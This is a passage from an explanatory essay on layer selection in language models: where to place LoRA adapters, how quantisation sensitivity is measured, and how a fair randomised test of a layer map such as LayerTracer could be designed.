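On GSM8K math problems, adapters in early layers beat adapters in late layers by 14.5 points, and even beat adapters in every layer. Labiosa and colleagues had found late layers slightly better than early ones in Qwen2.5-7B, on GSM8K problems that contained typing errors. Xu and colleagues conclude that there is no universal rule, and suggest spacing adapters evenly when it is unclear whether a new task resembles earlier ones.

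The Qwen3-8B results include neither a random choice of layers nor a score for the model without adapters, and the lack of a no-adapter score may be a serious omission. The Alibaba report gives the Qwen3-0.6B base model, without adapters, a score of 58.4 on GSM8K with four solved examples in the prompt. The 8B model with adapters in its late layers scored only three points more, so it may well have done better without them. In that case, the table would again show which choice of layers harmed the model least.

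In Llama 2 7B, the number of adapted layers mattered far more than their position. Adapters in five layers scored between 7.9 and 8.8 on GSM8K wherever they were placed, whereas adapters in all layers scored 20.2.

Training time and memory are firmer reasons to prefer late layers. Updating a layer requires carrying gradients back to it from the output, so late adapters need a shorter backward pass and less memory. In GPT-2 Medium, adapters in the lowest-scoring, late layers took 30 to 34 percent less time to train than early ones and used 56 percent less memory. LayerTracer's experiment should show a similar saving when only the deep half trains, but Wu and colleagues report 112 hours for the deep half and 107 for the shallow half. Their software may not have stopped the backward pass at the earliest trained layer.

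### Which matrix, and which weights

PLoP, a method from 2026, chooses which types of weight matrix to adapt instead of which layers. According to *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026), it scores each type by the size of its internal features and adapts only selected types, usually across many layers. The paper's own method, DomLoRA, trains one adapter at a single place in the model, and the paper reports strong performance with far fewer trainable weights. If one adapter can be enough, a good result from training a chosen group of layers does not show that the task needed that group.

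The kind of training can also affect whether an informed choice beats a random one. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) trained a fixed number of entries in an adapter matrix and varied which ones. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate given answers, random entries did about as well as entries chosen by their gradients. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, training random entries did not improve on the base model, while training the gradient-chosen entries matched an ordinary adapter.

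They attribute the difference to how steady the gradients are. In supervised training, the gradients point in similar directions from step to step, so almost any set of entries accumulates a useful change. In GRPO, the direction changes at nearly every step, and only entries whose gradients keep the same sign retain their updates. They selected individual weights, not layers, but the experiment shows why a random control from one kind of training can't be used as the control for another.

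### Storing layers at lower precision

The best layers to compress are those whose weights can be changed with little harm to the model's performance. Quantisation, a compression method, stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small number of values. If a group of weights lies between −0.6 and 0.6, four bits allow 16 values spaced 0.08 apart, and a weight of 0.13 becomes 0.12. Two bits allow only four values, spaced 0.4 apart, and the same weight becomes 0.2.

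To measure a layer's sensitivity to quantisation, a researcher rounds only that layer's weights and records the rise in loss. Sensitive layers can then keep more bits. For instance, if the layers are equal in size, storing half of them at eight bits and half at two takes about as much memory as storing them all at five.

This sensitivity may come from a single outlier weight rather than from stored knowledge. Adding a weight of 6 to the group above would stretch the range and widen the four-bit spacing from 0.08 to 0.44, which could make an otherwise unimportant layer look critical. Storing the outlier separately would remove the problem without changing where knowledge is stored.

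A linear probe is a risky guide to which layers can safely have their weights rounded. If a probe reads parts of speech best after layer 4, rounding the weights of any later layer cannot affect that reading, because the hidden state after layer 4 is computed before the later layers run. The damage from rounding has to be checked at the model's final output, because the same probe would always show the later layers as safe to compress, even if the model needs them to produce its answer.

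Training after rounding can also make a layer map less useful. The Alibaba team reduced its 28-layer, 300-million-parameter model to four-bit weights, then trained the rounded model to imitate the original. The average score over 11 tests fell from 50.00 to 49.59. The C-Eval score rose by 1.4 points, while the score on a set of Chinese mathematics problems fell by 2.4. The team did not compare layers, so we can't tell which ones were sensitive before the extra training. But a better allocation of bits could have raised the average by little more than the 0.41 points lost.

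### A fair test of a layer map

A fair test of LayerTracer would start by scoring the original Qwen3-0.6B model on the same prompts as the trained versions. The researchers would fix the 14 layers selected using the map in advance, then draw 19 random sets of 14 layers for comparison. If the map were useless, its set would still have a 5 percent chance of scoring highest of the 20. Some of the random sets should be blocks of consecutive layers, because neighbouring layers may behave differently from scattered ones.

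Each set would need several training runs with different seeds, so that the data comes in a different random order each time. Shorter runs would make this practical. Training on 262 billion tokens took between 107 and 141 hours, so training on one percent of them should take less than an hour and a half. Three runs for each of the 20 sets would need roughly 64 to 85 hours on the same server, less than any one of the original runs. Trying three learning rates would triple the time, but it would prevent a poor setting from deciding the result. The researchers could then repeat the best and worst sets at full length, in case the ranking changes with more training.

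The map should also be tested against simple rules such as "train the first half". At the midpoint, LayerTracer selects the same layers as that rule, so success there could not show that its measurements helped. A better test would use a model or a number of layers for which the map and a rule based only on depth select different layers. The predicted advantage of training 19 layers over 14 could be a second test, as long as each group size had its own random sets of layers for comparison.

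The researchers should measure both accuracy on the old exam questions, with the options rotated, and loss on new text that the model did not see in training. Accuracy alone would favour layers that hardly change, and the untouched model would probably score highest. They should therefore compare the sets of layers once each has reached the same loss on the new text, and see which set preserves the most of the model's original accuracy.
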